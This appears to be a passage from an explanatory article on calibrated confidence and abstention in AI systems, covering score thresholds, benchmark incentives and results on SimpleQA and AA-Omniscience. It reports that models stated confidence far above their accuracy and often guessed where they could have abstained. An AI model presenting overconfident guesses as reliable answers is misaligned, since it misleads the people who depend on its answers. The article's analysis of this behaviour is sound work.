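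To filter out such patients, TRUECAM averages the network's highest class probability over parts of the slide and flags patients whose average is low. This separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for an ordinary network. But to catch 99% of the patients with other cancers, the filter also had to reject 39% of the patients it should have accepted. TRUECAM therefore lets some patients with other cancers through and makes the prediction sets larger to allow for them.

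Cancers of other organs are a fairly easy test of whether a model can flag unfamiliar cases. A rare lung cancer that looks much like one of the two common types would probably be harder to flag, just as Hein and colleagues' classifiers still gave high confidence scores to photographs of classes they weren't trained on.

### When to answer

Once a model has a calibrated confidence, the decision to answer depends on how bad an error would be. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an error cost *L* points and abstaining earn 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of

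*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct and *L* is the penalty for a wrong one. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so guessing always raises the expected score. With penalties of 1, 3 and 9, the thresholds are 50%, 75% and 90%. The 60% threshold in Kang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 corresponds to a penalty of 1.5.

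The right confidence threshold for the brain-tumour classifier Hetairos depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Hetairos assigns tumours to 102 types and marks a prediction as high-confidence if its probability is above 0.5, according to The Brighter Side's *New AI system identifies 102 brain tumor types in minutes*. In one validation set, 70% of the predictions were high-confidence, and 88% of those were right, compared with 46% of the rest. With a penalty of 1, it is sensible to answer only the high-confidence cases, because they average a score of 0.76 and the others would average −0.08. With a penalty of 9, even the high-confidence cases average −0.20, so the threshold should be higher.

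The rule fails if the confidence is wrong. Gemma 3 4B stated about 94% confidence but was right 16% of the time. With a penalty of 3, it would clear the 75% threshold for answering and lose an average of 2.36 points per answer.

It also assumes that abstaining does no harm. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they had no model, apparently because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. If abstaining loses *a* points, the threshold falls to (*L* − *a*)/(1 + *L*). For example, if a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining loses 1, the threshold is 50% instead of 75%.

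### What scoring does to a cautious model

Tests rarely penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for "I don't know". Under its grading guide, that response may still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues measured the effect of this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of early 2026. The models first answered as usual. The researchers then added a simple check, in which the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The published scores imply the following approximate results.

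| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed at least a third of each model's errors, and about two-thirds for three of them. But it also removed some right answers, which lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to rank high on accuracy would leave it out. Gemini lost 10 right answers for every 19 errors the check prevented, which is worthwhile if a right answer earns one point and an error loses more than about half a point. For the other three models, even smaller penalties would justify the check.

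Next, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question. They gave partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, which creates the same incentive. When this credit was equivalent to an error penalty of 1, the check raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5, from 0.22 to 0.26 for Grok and from 0.14 to 0.17 for Claude. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. When the stated rule had no penalty for errors, they replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy slightly.

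Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted, although it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. Most of the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough.

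Like other measures of disagreement, the check misses mistakes that a model repeats. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer. A model therefore has to infer from the context how much an error would matter.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows how accuracy can mislead. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was more accurate, answering 20.6% of questions correctly compared with GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, but it also got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions and got only about 9% of those right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

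### Recent abstention scores

Some newer models still combine high accuracy with frequent guessing. Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, at 57%, but also had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten.

That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten of its answers were wrong. GPT-5.5 failed on 43% of questions, so it answered about 38% wrongly and abstained on about 5%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would earn about 0.19 points per question. With a penalty of 3, it would lose more than half a point per question.

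By the same measure, the rate in the SimpleQA results above is about 86% for GPT-5, over 90% for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and about 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained on a third of the questions without being instructed to. The rates from the two tests are only loosely comparable because the questions differ. OpenAI has also released newer models since GPT-5.5. But the spread among models of similar age suggests that the tendency to guess depends heavily on training and is not fixed by what a model knows.

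### Searching instead of abstaining

A low confidence score can also trigger a search. Searching is better than abstaining when a reliable source is likely to contain the answer and an answer is worth more than the search costs. Suppose a search costs *k* points, finds a relevant document with probability *r*, and leads to an answer that is right with probability *q*. If the system abstains whenever it finds nothing, searching earns an average of

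*r* × (*q* − *L*(1 − *q*)) − *k*.

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a deduction of 0.1 for each search and answers that are right 95% of the time, searching has an expected score of 0.30 even if half of the searches find nothing, compared with 0 for abstaining at once. For a birthday that nobody has published, *r* is zero, so a search only lowers the score and the best reply is still "I don't know".

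The rare-disease study tests this well because the missing information exists in a database. Jiang and colleagues built a program that compares a patient's findings with 8,553 disease profiles and ranks the diseases by how well they match. It ranked the right ultra-rare disease first in 25.6% of cases, compared with at most 4.6% for the eight small language models. In the 10% of cases where its best match led the second by the most, it was right 74% to 81% of the time. Four of the small models were right in only 2% to 18% of the cases selected by their own stated confidence.

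For more common diseases, which the language models had presumably learned more about, most of the small models did better than the program. They were right in 36% to 41% of cases, compared with 31% for the program. Even on ultra-rare diseases, DeepSeek V4 Pro came close enough to the program that the difference could be chance. Searching therefore makes the most sense when the model is weak on the subject and the source covers it well.

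The program's 25.6% may be too high because some of the disease profiles came from the same publications as the patient records. Jiang and colleagues removed findings supported only by a patient's own publication, but a stricter control reduced the figure to 5.2%. Selecting confident cases also excluded all 217 sampled patients with only one or two recorded findings, although the program was right about them nearly as often as about patients with eight to eleven findings.

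A search system also needs its own test for when to abstain, since it will return a best match even if nothing relevant exists. Jiang and colleagues studied this with a search program that matches scientific claims to research abstracts. The gap between the two highest scores was a better predictor of whether the top abstract was relevant than the top score alone (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.76). But when they deleted some of the relevant abstracts, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that no relevant abstract remained. Two irrelevant abstracts can differ widely in score, so a large gap is not evidence that the collection contains a relevant one.
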